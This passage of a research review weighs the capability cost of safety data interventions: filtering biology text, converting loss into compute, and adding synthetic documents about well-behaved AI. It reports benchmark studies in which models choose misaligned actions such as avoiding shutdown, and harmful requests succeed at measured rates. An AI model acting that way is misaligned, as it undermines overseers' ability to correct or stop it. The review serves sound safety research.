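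For MMLU, this measure doesn't settle the question either. In the OLMo 2 models, the standard deviation of scores over the last 30 checkpoints was 2.3% of the average score at 7 billion parameters but only 0.6% at 13 billion. For a model that scores 45%, these are 1.0 and 0.3 points. The 1.71-point drop would be 1.2 times the standard deviation of a gap between two runs using the 7-billion figure, and 4.5 times using the 13-billion figure. The 2.3% figure may come from a few odd checkpoints, because random samples of five almost never gave a value within 20% of it. The drop is therefore probably more than noise, but one pair of runs can't establish that. All four filtered models scored below the baseline on MMLU, but this adds little evidence because they share the same baseline run. If that run scored high by chance, all four filters would look harmful.

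Some training runs also go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across their 50 runs, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Both had sudden spikes in loss during training. If either model in a pair came from such a run, the difference in their scores would mostly be due to the spike. Researchers can at least check the loss curves for spikes before comparing scores.

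Madaan and colleagues didn't test LAMBADA, but O'Brien and colleagues' models give a rough idea of its noise. The two models whose midtraining data was filtered with the classifier scored within about 2 points of each other, and so did the two whose midtraining data was filtered with the keyword list, even though the pretraining filters differed within each pair. The pairs' averages are almost 5 points apart, and the unfiltered model scored close to the keyword-list pair. With only two models in each group, this points only tentatively to the text that replaced deleted documents in midtraining, rather than chance variation between training runs, as the cause of the gap. The testing procedure may also matter, since the unfiltered model scored almost 5 points higher in O'Brien and colleagues' second experiment. The choice of passages can't explain that change, and neither can variation between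 training runs if both scores come from the same copy of the model.

Variation between runs can be larger in other kinds of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating fine-tuning, a shorter stage after pretraining, with different seeds. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar from the choice of questions. The pretraining results above are less one-sided, so researchers can't assume a fixed ratio and need to measure the variation for their own recipe.

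Noise also makes it harder to predict a large model's results from a small one's. Heineman and colleagues compared pairs of the 25 text collections used in *DataDecide*. The collection that did better with 150 million parameters also did better with a billion in 89% of pairs on MMLU, 73% on PIQA and 51% on Minerva MATH, where chance is 50%. Using task loss raised the Minerva MATH figure to 90%. A filtered corpus usually differs from its unfiltered version much less than these collections differ from each other, so a small drop or gain in capability measured in a small model could easily change sign in a larger one.

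### Showing that any loss is small

"No significant drop" can mean that the test was too small to detect one. Suppose that a filtered and an unfiltered model get the same score on the 454 biology questions. The 95% interval for the difference is ±6.5 points with independent errors and about ±4.6 with pairing. The result is therefore compatible with no loss and with a real loss of 4 points. A shorter test gives a wider interval, which makes it easier to report no significant drop.

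A developer who wants to adopt a filter needs evidence that any loss is small enough to accept. To get it, the researcher states a margin M before training, which is the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the real loss is at least M until the data show otherwise. The filter passes only if

observed drop + 1.645 × SE_diff < M.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a loss matters. With this multiplier, a filter whose real loss is M or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. Under this rule, a small or noisy test makes the filter more likely to fail.

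O'Brien and colleagues' MMLU results illustrate the rule. With the keyword list in pretraining and the classifier added in midtraining, the score fell by 0.10 points. The paired standard error is about 0.42, so the upper limit on the loss is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.42 ≈ 0.8 points, and this filter passes with a margin of 1 point. With the keyword list in both stages, the limit is 2.4 points, so that filter passes with a margin of 3 but not 2. These limits leave out variation between runs. Including the 0.81 points from Madaan and colleagues' multiple-choice results gives a standard error of √(0.42² + 0.81²) ≈ 0.91, which raises the first limit to 1.6 points. The first filter then no longer passes with a margin of 1 point, though this limit is cautious because the two figures partly count the same noise.

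On the biology test, even a filter that does no damage would often fail. Such a filter has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is at least 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84), or 5.8 points with pairing. With a margin of 2 points, the same chance would require about 3,900 questions, more than eight times as many as the test has. Researchers could write more biology questions or use answer probabilities to get more information from the existing ones.

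Tests against a margin seem to be rare in research on language models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which look for changes in either direction, with bounds fixed in advance. It adapts a method for checking whether changes that make a model cheaper to run also make its output worse. That method included a comparison with no true effect and others with known effects. A filtering study could do the same by comparing two unfiltered runs, which should pass the test, and by testing a model trained without any biology text, which should fail. If that model passed, the test would be too weak to show that a real filter does little harm to capability.

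The margin depends on how much capability the developer is willing to lose, so it can't be calculated from statistics. It should also differ between subjects, because a 1-point limit on the overall MMLU score would allow a drop of more than 30 points on the two biology subjects if scores on the other subjects stayed the same. Setting the margins before training prevents researchers from choosing ones that the results already meet.

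### The price of repeated runs

The direct way to deal with variation between runs is to train each model several times and compare the averages. To find a drop δ 80% of the time, a researcher needs about

k = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of each model, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. (The 15.7 is 2 × 2.80².) Halving the drop to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

The table counts each run as about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, the figure from Tice and colleagues, and uses the two values of σ for MMLU from Madaan and colleagues. It leaves out the error from the choice of questions and treats σ as already known.

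| MMLU format | σ | Drop to detect | Runs of each model | Total H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.57 | 1 point | 6 | 240,000 |
| Multiple choice | 0.57 | 0.5 points | 21 | 840,000 |
| Cloze | 0.22 | 1 point | 1 | 40,000 |
| Cloze | 0.22 | 0.5 points | 4 | 160,000 |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a single pair of runs costs $80,000, and the runs in the most expensive row cost nearly $1.7 million. Choosing a less noisy test format saves far more than any discount on computing. Each additional filter needs its own runs, but all the filters can share the same unfiltered runs.

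Few filtering studies repeat their pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues say the cost kept them from measuring variation across seeds. The error bars on their main results come from testing each model with eight versions of the prompt, so they don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. Glarou and Jaggi list their single pretraining seed as a limitation. They average some results over three seeds, but these seeds are for fine-tuning the finished models on medical text.

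Results at several model sizes can partly make up for missing repeats. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, biology task loss rose at every size by more than the differences between sizes, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. General task loss rose at some sizes and fell at others, so its change can't be told apart from zero. This comparison treats the four sizes as repeats of one experiment, so it would miss a cost that appears only in larger models.

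Small models also take little enough compute to train repeatedly. Heineman and colleagues' 20 runs of billion-parameter models took 23,000 GPU-hours in total, slightly more than one of Tice and colleagues' runs. Researchers can use repeated small runs to estimate how noisy a benchmark is before starting a large one, although the noise may change with model size.

For larger models, researchers could repeat only the midtraining stage, which covers 50 of the 550 billion tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' recipe. At Tice and colleagues' rate, each repeat would take about 1,800 H100-hours, so ten would take less compute than one full run. O'Brien and colleagues released the checkpoints from just before this stage for both filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could run midtraining from them several times, with the documents in a different order each time. This would miss variation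 that arises earlier in training, but it would directly test the stage in which most of the MMLU drop seems to have occurred.

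## How can a cost be expressed as training compute?

Suppose a filter raises the loss on biology text from 3.000 to 3.015. That is only half a percent, but loss falls so slowly as training compute grows that the last half percent of improvement may have taken a tenth of the compute. Researchers therefore convert the loss difference into compute by estimating how much an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. They count the rest of the filtered model's training compute as wasted.

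Shilov and colleagues explain that raw loss is hard to judge because equal reductions can require very different amounts of data and compute. Cutting the loss from 10 to 9 is easy because a model that bad is close to guessing, but cutting it from 3 to 2 takes far more of both. A difference of 0.01 therefore means little unless we know how steeply the loss was falling at that point.

### From loss to compute

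To find out, a researcher trains several unfiltered models with different amounts of compute and measures their loss on the same test. The results usually lie close to a power law,

L = α × C^(−β),

where C is the training compute, α sets the height of the curve and β sets how fast the loss falls. If an unfiltered model trained with compute C has loss L_u and the filtered model has loss L_f, the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach L_f is

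C_eq = C × (L_u / L_f)^(1/β),

and the compute-equivalent cost is

cost = 1 − C_eq / C.

For the biology example, assume that β is 0.05. Doubling the compute then lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so half a percent is a sizeable share of what a doubling achieves. The formula gives

C_eq / C = (3.000 / 3.015)^20 ≈ 0.905,

a cost of about 9.5%. For small differences there is a shortcut, which is to divide the percentage rise in loss by β (0.5% / 0.05 = 10%). The result depends heavily on the exponent. The same rise costs about 5% of the compute if β is 0.1, and 15% if β is 0.03.

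Noise in the loss grows by the same factor. With β at 0.05, a chance difference of 0.1% in loss between two training runs looks like a 2% difference in compute.

The shape of the curve matters more for large differences in loss. No model can predict text perfectly, so many researchers add a floor that the loss can't go below. Suppose the floor is 2.0 and the part of the loss above it falls with an exponent of 0.15. At a loss of 3, this curve is exactly as steep as the one without a floor, and both give a cost of about 9.5% for the biology example. But if a filter raises the loss from 3 to 4, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with 1/315 of the compute on the curve without a floor, or 1/102 on the curve with one. Both curves might fit the same few models equally well.

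The compute-equivalent cost may understate how much extra compute the filtered model needs to catch up. A developer would have to train it for longer on filtered data, where the loss may fall more slowly. If β is 0.04 on the filtered data, making up the half percent takes 13% more compute, compared with 10.5% if β is still 0.05.

### Slowdown on the target domain

Rathi and Radford applied the conversion to medicine, their target domain. They express the result as a slowdown, C / C_eq, so a cost of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute used to train that model.

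These figures, including the 7,000, measure how well the filters worked, not their capability cost, so a larger slowdown is better. Applying the same conversion to the losses on biology or general text would give the capability cost. Rathi and Radford plot those losses but don't report them as compute.

The 7,000-fold slowdown is also less certain than the 30-fold one. To convert a loss into compute, Rathi and Radford joined the results of their unfiltered models with straight lines on a logarithmic plot. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters, well inside their range of 61 million to 1.8 billion. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one with about 22 million. Their models span a factor of only about 900 in compute,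 so the larger figure seems to depend on extending the line below the smallest model.

Part of the slowdown may also come from how token removal affects word prediction, rather than from missing knowledge. Token removal never trains the model to predict medical words, so the model may give them a low probability even where the context makes them obvious. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours methods that intervene on the loss directly, which is why they also used exams and open questions. The gap between the two methods is much smaller on those tests, though the token-filtered models did somewhat worse on one of the two medical exams.

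### The cost on wanted knowledge

Shilov and colleagues also applied the conversion to knowledge the model should keep. They trained unfiltered models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and fitted a separate power law for each group of topics. The table gives the compute-equivalent cost for their largest models. A negative cost means an unfiltered model would need extra compute to match them.

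| Method | Biology (target) | Adjacent topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Biology confined to removable parameters | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter appears equivalent to training with 15% more compute or with two thirds less, depending on which articles are in the test. A study that reports a single compute-equivalent cost therefore needs to state which text it tested on.

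The 5% in the bottom right is the penalty for confining biology to removable parameters, not for filtering. The paper also gives it as 6%, in its introduction and once in the appendix, without explaining the difference, which could be due to rounding. If an unfiltered model needs 5.3% less compute to match the result, the modified model has used 5.6% more than the unfiltered model needs, and these figures round to 5% and 6%. The appendix describes the 6% as the computational cost of the masking operations, which is misleading because Shilov and colleagues calculated the penalty from the final losses, so it doesn't include any extra time that masking adds to each training step.

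The gap between 5% and 6% is smaller than the likely error. Removing biology allowed only about 3.8% more training on everything else, yet the weak filter's gain on general topics was 10%. Some of the excess could come from network capacity that biology no longer occupied, but a curve fitted to four small models could also be off by several percent, which would be as large as the 5% penalty.

A developer who wants to offer the full model, with its biology knowledge, to vetted users faces another cost. Even before Shilov and colleagues removed the reserved parameters, their model had a compute-equivalent cost of 85% on biology, because biology text had trained only a small part of the network. Letting biology text update more of the network reduced this to 30%. But removing the reserved parameters then raised the cost to only 88%, instead of 99%, so the public version kept more of the unwanted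 knowledge.

Roland and colleagues use a version of the conversion that needs only one unfiltered training run. They measure the unfiltered model's loss at many points during training, fit a curve to the results, and find the point where the loss matches the filtered model's. Losses measured before the learning rate decays are a little too high, but they also take the fully trained unfiltered model's loss from the curve, which should cancel part of this error.

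In their 800-million-parameter models, filtering cost 1% of the baseline's effective compute on general text. A large cost was unlikely, because they had removed no more than 1% of the training text. The target domains consisted partly of scientific papers, so they also added other papers, processed in the same way, to the general training data. Otherwise a filtered model might have scored worse on a target domain simply because it had seldom seen the layout of a paper.

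Most other studies report only raw losses. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, token filtering raised the largest model's loss on general web text by 0.06. If the unfiltered model's loss was about 3, this increase is equivalent to training with 18% less compute if the scaling exponent is 0.1, or 33% less if it is 0.05. The effect is much larger than it looks from the raw loss, though a weaker filter would probably have a smaller one.

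Measuring costs in compute also lets a developer add different kinds together. For example, a developer could add the roughly 2% extra compute that Glarou and Jaggi's suppression steps use, the compute used to run a filter, and the compute equivalent of any knowledge the model loses.

### Does the cost grow with model size?

Developers care about models far larger than any in these experiments, so how the cost changes with model size matters more to them than the cost at one size. There is good evidence that filters remove their target more thoroughly as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown on medicine increased with model size for both token and document filtering. Roland and colleagues saw the same pattern in filtered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

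Roland and colleagues suggest a reason. A small model improves on virology papers mostly by learning grammar and common words, which it can pick up from any text. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its improvement comes from facts that appear only in virology papers. Removing the papers therefore takes away a greater share of the larger model's improvement in virology.

The evidence on wanted knowledge is weaker. Roland and colleagues found that the compute-equivalent cost was small at every model size, both on general text and on virology when they chose to keep it. This is the most direct evidence available because it is already measured in compute. But the filter in that experiment removed only text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which made up less than 1% of the total. None of these is close to virology, so the result is weak evidence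 about subjects adjacent to the removed ones. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

Glarou and Jaggi did test an adjacent subject at several model sizes. The table gives the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The medical and biology columns use exam questions.

| Parameters | Medical, document filter | Biology, document filter | General text, document filter | Biology, token filter | Biology, filter and suppression |
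|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | −0.03 | +0.80 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.02 | +0.61 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | −0.02 | +0.72 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | −0.02 | +1.01 | +0.59 |

With document filtering, the damage to biology has no consistent trend with size. With token filtering, it jumps at the largest size, but Glarou and Jaggi hid 20% of the tokens there instead of 15%. They also used weaker suppression at that size, which may explain part of the final drop in the last column. Only the first three rows give a fair comparison for those two methods.

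A constant difference in loss can correspond to a growing difference in compute as models get larger. Suppose a filter always adds 0.03 to the loss and β is 0.05. For a small model with a loss of 4, this is equivalent to training with 14% less compute. For a larger model with a loss of 3, it is equivalent to 18% less, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. This may also be why the medical column shows no growth although Rathi and Radford found a growing slowdown. Glarou and Jaggi would need to fit curves to their unfiltered models to find out whether the effect on biology, measured in compute, also grows.

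Protein models give the widest range of sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtering viral proteins out of the training data hurt performance on them more with every increase in size, while the loss on other proteins hardly changed. Scaling from the smallest to the largest size improved the unfiltered model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins by 0.196, measured as a correlation with laboratory results. The filtered model improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, it improved 99% as much as the unfiltered model, with a 95% interval of 96% to 103%.

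That clearly separates the target from everything else, but it is less conclusive about small costs. The researchers showed statistically that the change in non-viral loss was within 0.02 of zero. If the loss was about 2 and the exponent 0.05, a rise of 0.02 would be equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. Even a rise of 0.008, the largest change they observed in either direction, would be equivalent to losing 8%. Protein models may have a quite different exponent, but a margin for loss is hard to interpret without one.

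### Extrapolating to much larger models

The largest models in these text experiments are small by commercial standards. Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, and Shilov and colleagues' largest took about 8 × 10¹⁸. A leading developer's model, assumed here to take 10²⁶ operations, would need about 30,000 times as much training compute as the first and 13 million times as much as the second.

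Over such distances, even a tiny difference in slope matters. Suppose the loss on general text falls with an exponent of 0.0500 without a filter and 0.0495 with one. Across the range of sizes that Shilov and colleagues trained, this would raise the filtered model's loss by 0.2%, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise. By 10²⁶ operations, it would add another 0.8%, equivalent to about 15% of the compute. The experiments so far can't rule out such a difference in either direction.

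The cost of filtering could plausibly shrink or grow with model size. Rathi and Radford argue that large models learn more from each example, so they can recover wanted knowledge from the text that an aggressive filter leaves behind. The cost would then shrink with size, though heavier filtering still did damage at 521 million parameters, the largest size tested. Roland and colleagues' explanation for the trend in target removal suggests that the cost to adjacent subjects would grow instead. If larger models depend more on specialised text, they should also lose more when a filter deletes biology papers by mistake.

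The trend in target removal may not continue either. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a hazardous subject from the few documents a filter misses or from material a user puts in the prompt. The same filter would then provide less safety, even if its capability cost stayed the same.

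## What does adding or reweighting data cost?

When a filter removes text on a subject, researchers can look for damage in the subjects closest to it. They have no such obvious place to look when an intervention adds text. If a developer adds billions of tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems behave well, the model could get worse at chemistry, arithmetic or spelling, and the subject of the new text is little help in predicting which. Researchers therefore test a wide range of abilities, and each extra test increases the chance of mistaking noise for a loss.

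The developer doesn't have to delete anything either. Capability can still fall, because the new text displaces other text or changes the mix. For a small addition, displacement should cost very little. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages. With their best data, 7-billion-parameter models scored about 51% on MMLU after 280 billion tokens and 64% after 2.6 trillion. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the amount of text, training on 1% less lowers it by

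13 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(2,600/280) ≈ 0.06 points.

A loss of several points from a 1% addition must therefore have another cause.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most detailed test of such an addition, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on DCLM. They wrote 2,671 scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. For each scenario, language models produced about 2,800 documents, totaling about 2 million tokens, in which an AI takes the aligned action. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots.

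Adding the documents to pretraining and midtraining, at about 1% of the text, cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On 1,503 other scenarios, for which there were no documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out discussion of AI had a weaker effect, reducing the share to 31% on the first set of scenarios and 22% on the second.

Tice and colleagues measured any loss of capability by giving every model the same post-training (the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant) and testing it on seven benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The model in the last column got the documents during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Half of those tokens were synthetic and half were repeated from the midtraining data.

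| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Filtered | Documents throughout | Documents in midtraining only | Documents after midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
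| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

Tice and colleagues report a drop of 2 to 4 points for the three models given documents. In the averages here, which are recalculated from the rounded scores, the largest drop is 4.6 points.

The filtered model lost only 1.4 points, half of that on CUTE, although the filter replaced over nine times as much text as the documents added. But these benchmarks are a poor test of this filter. Machine-learning terms such as "neural networks" triggered it most often, so any damage is most likely to be to the model's knowledge of machine learning, and that would barely change an average over MMLU's 57 subjects.

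Two of the larger drops were on MMLU and PIQA. On MMLU, both models that got the documents late scored 47%, down from the baseline's 53%. That is a loss of about a fifth of the baseline's score above chance, though Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely consistent. On PIQA, which has two answer choices, the model given documents throughout scored 55%, not far above chance. This probably doesn't reflect lost knowledge of how everyday objects work. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, an unfiltered model from the same pretraining run scored 76% before any post-training, ten points more than Tice and colleagues' post-trained baseline. The PIQA score therefore seems to depend heavily on the later training stages or on how the test presents the questions.

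### Was the original mix tuned to the tests?

Tice and colleagues suggest that the drops occur because DCLM's creators had optimised it on some of the same benchmarks, so any untuned addition would move the mix away from a local optimum. If so, the model has lost an advantage on particular tests rather than general capability, and a developer could regain that advantage by tuning the new mix.

DCLM's history makes this plausible. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments with different training sets and amounts of compute. They judged the results on MMLU and on averages over larger groups of tasks, and one of those groups includes ARC Easy. Changing only the details of the quality filter produced MMLU scores between 35% and 44%. Tice and colleagues count MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA as tuned benchmarks. The model given documents throughout training lost an average of 7.3 points on those four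 and 1.0 points on the other three.

However, the other three benchmarks had less room to fall. PopQA started at 11%, and IFEval probably depends mostly on post-training, which was the same for every model. The filtered model also fits the explanation poorly, because its training mix changed far more but it lost only 0.8 points on the tuned benchmarks.

There is a mathematical difficulty as well. Near a smooth peak, moving a share ε of the training text away from the best mix lowers the score by about

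loss ≈ k × ε²,

where k measures how sharp the peak is. If moving 10% of the text costs 5 points, moving 1% costs only 0.05. This rule covers only ingredients that were part of the tuning, and documents about AI were not. Adding them could lower scores in direct proportion to their share. But that would be a cost of the documents themselves, and adjusting the rest of the mix might not recover it.

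Further runs in the paper's appendix test this more directly. Tice and colleagues added documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action, and they added the aligned documents to the filtered corpus. If the damage comes from disturbing the data mix, similar amounts of similar text should do similar damage. The table shows the change in points compared with the model trained on the same corpus without added documents.

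| Documents | Corpus | When added | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Unfiltered | Throughout | −2 | −11 | −5 | −11 |
| Aligned | Unfiltered | Midtraining | −6 | −2 | +2 | −8 |
| Aligned | Unfiltered | After midtraining | −6 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Misaligned | Unfiltered | Throughout | −2 | −5 | +2 | −12 |
| Misaligned | Unfiltered | Midtraining | 0 | −1 | +1 | −8 |
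| Misaligned | Unfiltered | After midtraining | −1 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Aligned | Filtered | Throughout | 0 | +1 | −11 | +1 |
| Aligned | Filtered | Midtraining | −1 | −4 | −1 | +4 |
| Aligned | Filtered | After midtraining | −1 | −4 | +1 | −1 |

On the unfiltered corpus, the PIQA drop depends on when the documents were added and hardly at all on whether the AI in them behaves well. This is consistent with the added documents disturbing the data mix. But on the filtered corpus, the same aligned documents left PIQA about level or higher, and GSM8K fell by 11 points instead. The 6-point MMLU drop appears only with aligned documents on the unfiltered corpus. If untuned text had a general effect, the drops should be more consistent.

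The average score on the four tuned benchmarks, though, fell in all nine runs, by a mean of 2.6 points. The mean drop on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points. The nine runs share just two baselines, so if the unfiltered baseline scored high by chance, six of the runs would look worse than they should. Adding the documents probably lowered scores on these tests by a point or two, and most of the double-digit drops are probably quirks of single training runs or of how a model responds to a question format. The choice of questions can't explain those large drops, since 11 points on PIQA is about seven standard errors.

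### Experiments that would settle it

The simplest check is to train a second model with the same amount of neutral text instead. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used this design to study behaviour. They midtrained some models on synthetic documents about a set of rules and a control model on an equal number of tokens of unrelated documents, so the amount of extra training couldn't explain the difference. But the control text came from an ordinary midtraining corpus, so it differed from the synthetic documents in style as well as subject.

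Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, also matched the style. They generated two sets of advice conversations and stories, one from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and one from a handbook on careful work with no content about values. Each set had about 45 million tokens and came from nearly the same pipeline. They trained small add-ons to finished models on each set. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, but coding and tool use got worse. For one type of add-on, subtracting the version trained on the handbook set from the one trained on the constitution set removed much of this loss, so some of it probably came from the kind of text rather than the values in it. Results for small add-ons may not carry over to pretraining, but a neutral set like the handbook one would work equally well there.

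With both kinds of control, a researcher could split the cost into two parts:

S_web − S_aligned = (S_web − S_neutral) + (S_neutral − S_aligned).

S is the score after adding the same amount of ordinary web text, neutral synthetic documents or aligned documents. The first bracket is the drop in score from adding synthetic text of this kind, and the second is the drop due to its subject. If the tuned-mix explanation is right, nearly all of the drop should be in the first bracket. The same would be true if the synthetic text were poor training material, so the researcher would also have to retune the mix to distinguish the two explanations.

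Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe how to do that in *Olmix*. They train many small models on different mixes, fit a formula that predicts task loss from the proportions, and solve for the best mix. They found that mixes rank in much the same order on models with at least 15 million parameters as on billion-parameter models. The number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of ingredients, and their recipe uses 3(m + 1) runs for m ingredients. They also divided DCLM into 24 topics, so adding the synthetic documents would make 25 ingredients and require 78 runs. At 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens each, these runs would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.13% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. Training full-size models on the retuned mixes would take most of the compute.

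Reweighting can raise capability substantially as well as lower it. Over five changes to a collection that ended with 64 ingredients, *Olmix* reports results 12% better than weighting each ingredient by its size. A fair test therefore has to retune the baseline too, or the gain from tuning could hide a loss caused by the documents. The researcher would also have to fix the documents' share at 1%, because a search that optimizes only for capability would probably remove them. The final comparison should use benchmarks that were left out of the tuning. If the loss disappears on the tuned benchmarks but not on new ones, the tuning has improved test scores without restoring the lost ability.

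### Adding the documents late

Adding the documents only near the end of training takes a tenth or less of the synthetic text and lets a developer start from an existing model. The table compares the benefit with the cost in the runs by Tice and colleagues on the unfiltered corpus. Its figures for misaligned choices come from scenarios that the documents covered.

| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training | Drop in average capability score |
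|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45% | 35% | – |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 4.6 points |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 2.1 points |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 1.9 points |

Midtraining alone reduced capability less than half as much, but only about half of the benefit remained after post-training. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, about four fifths remained. Adding the documents after midtraining gave almost the full benefit and reduced capability by 1.9 points.

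Adding documents late also led to smaller drops in the other runs. With misaligned documents, the average drop was 3.3 points when they were added throughout training, 1.4 in midtraining and 0.4 afterwards. On the filtered corpus, adding aligned documents throughout led to a drop of 1.1 points, while the two late variants stayed within a point of their baseline. Part of the difference may be noise, because the late variants on the unfiltered corpus share a pretraining run with their baseline and the model given documents throughout does not. On MMLU, however, the two late variants dropped more than the model given documents throughout.

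Capability loss is best measured on data added late in training, because repeating those runs takes little compute. The extra billion tokens take about 36 GPU-hours at the rate of a full training run. Even with post-training included, researchers could train dozens of copies with aligned, neutral and ordinary text using less compute than it takes to train one model from scratch.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports results for a stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, that was midtrained on 340 million tokens of the documents by Tice and colleagues. One comparison model was midtrained on misaligned documents, and another had no midtraining. After post-training for reasoning, the three didn't differ significantly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on programming-contest problems. This suggests that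 adding such documents needn't reduce a capable model's performance much. But GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed.

The benefit was small too. The aligned documents improved answers to questions like those they covered, but on average made no significant difference when the model acted as an agent. Other studies found that the benefit can be fragile. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model to follow a charter instead of maximising profit, and it did so 90% of the time. When 2% of the later fine-tuning examples favoured profit, this fell to 13%. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports no loss of capabilities after training an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that encourage compassion for animals. But the benefit disappeared after 5,000 examples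 of unrelated instruction training, and even a small loss of capability is hard to justify for a benefit that ordinary post-training can erase.

### Rewritten pages and refusals

Maini and colleagues changed much more of the training data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmfulness. One model trained on the raw data and another only on pages that scored 0. A third trained on those pages plus rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3, and a fourth trained on all of that plus refusal dialogues and moral lessons made from the worst pages. The last row of the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after each model had some extra training on harmless mathematics data.

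| Benchmark | Raw data | Safe pages only | With rewritten pages | With refusals and moral lessons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| ARC Easy | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
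| Winogrande | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Successful harmful requests | 38.8 | 43.8 | 33.6 | 23.0 |

The average benchmark score hardly changed, and the model trained with rewritten pages scored 0.7 points higher than the one trained on raw data. More than half of that gain came from Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Some of the benchmarks couldn't have shown a loss, because every model was guessing among CommonsenseQA's five answer choices and MMLU scores were only just above chance. The final model's GSM8K score fell by a third, from 7.0% to 4.7%, but any change is hard to interpret when scores are this close to zero.

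TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, is more informative. Scores fell by about 2 points in both models trained on rewritten pages. Rewriting can drop names and dates, as it did with the Duluth postcard, so some loss of facts would be unsurprising, but a single run of each model isn't enough to establish it.

The gains may have nothing to do with safety, because the rewritten pages, which include podcasts and classroom lectures, may be better training text than the originals. Rewriting an equal number of harmless pages in the same way would show how much of the gain comes from the rewriting. Elsewhere, synthetic text has done about as well as real text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three midtraining runs of 10 billion tokens each. Average scores rose from 37.3% before midtraining to 44.0% with real web pages, 44.1% with questions and answers that a model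 wrote from such pages, and 43.9% with both. Real text was slightly better on MMLU and GSM8K. Synthetic text therefore doesn't have to lower scores, but those questions and answers covered many subjects, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents repeat the same few thousand scenarios.

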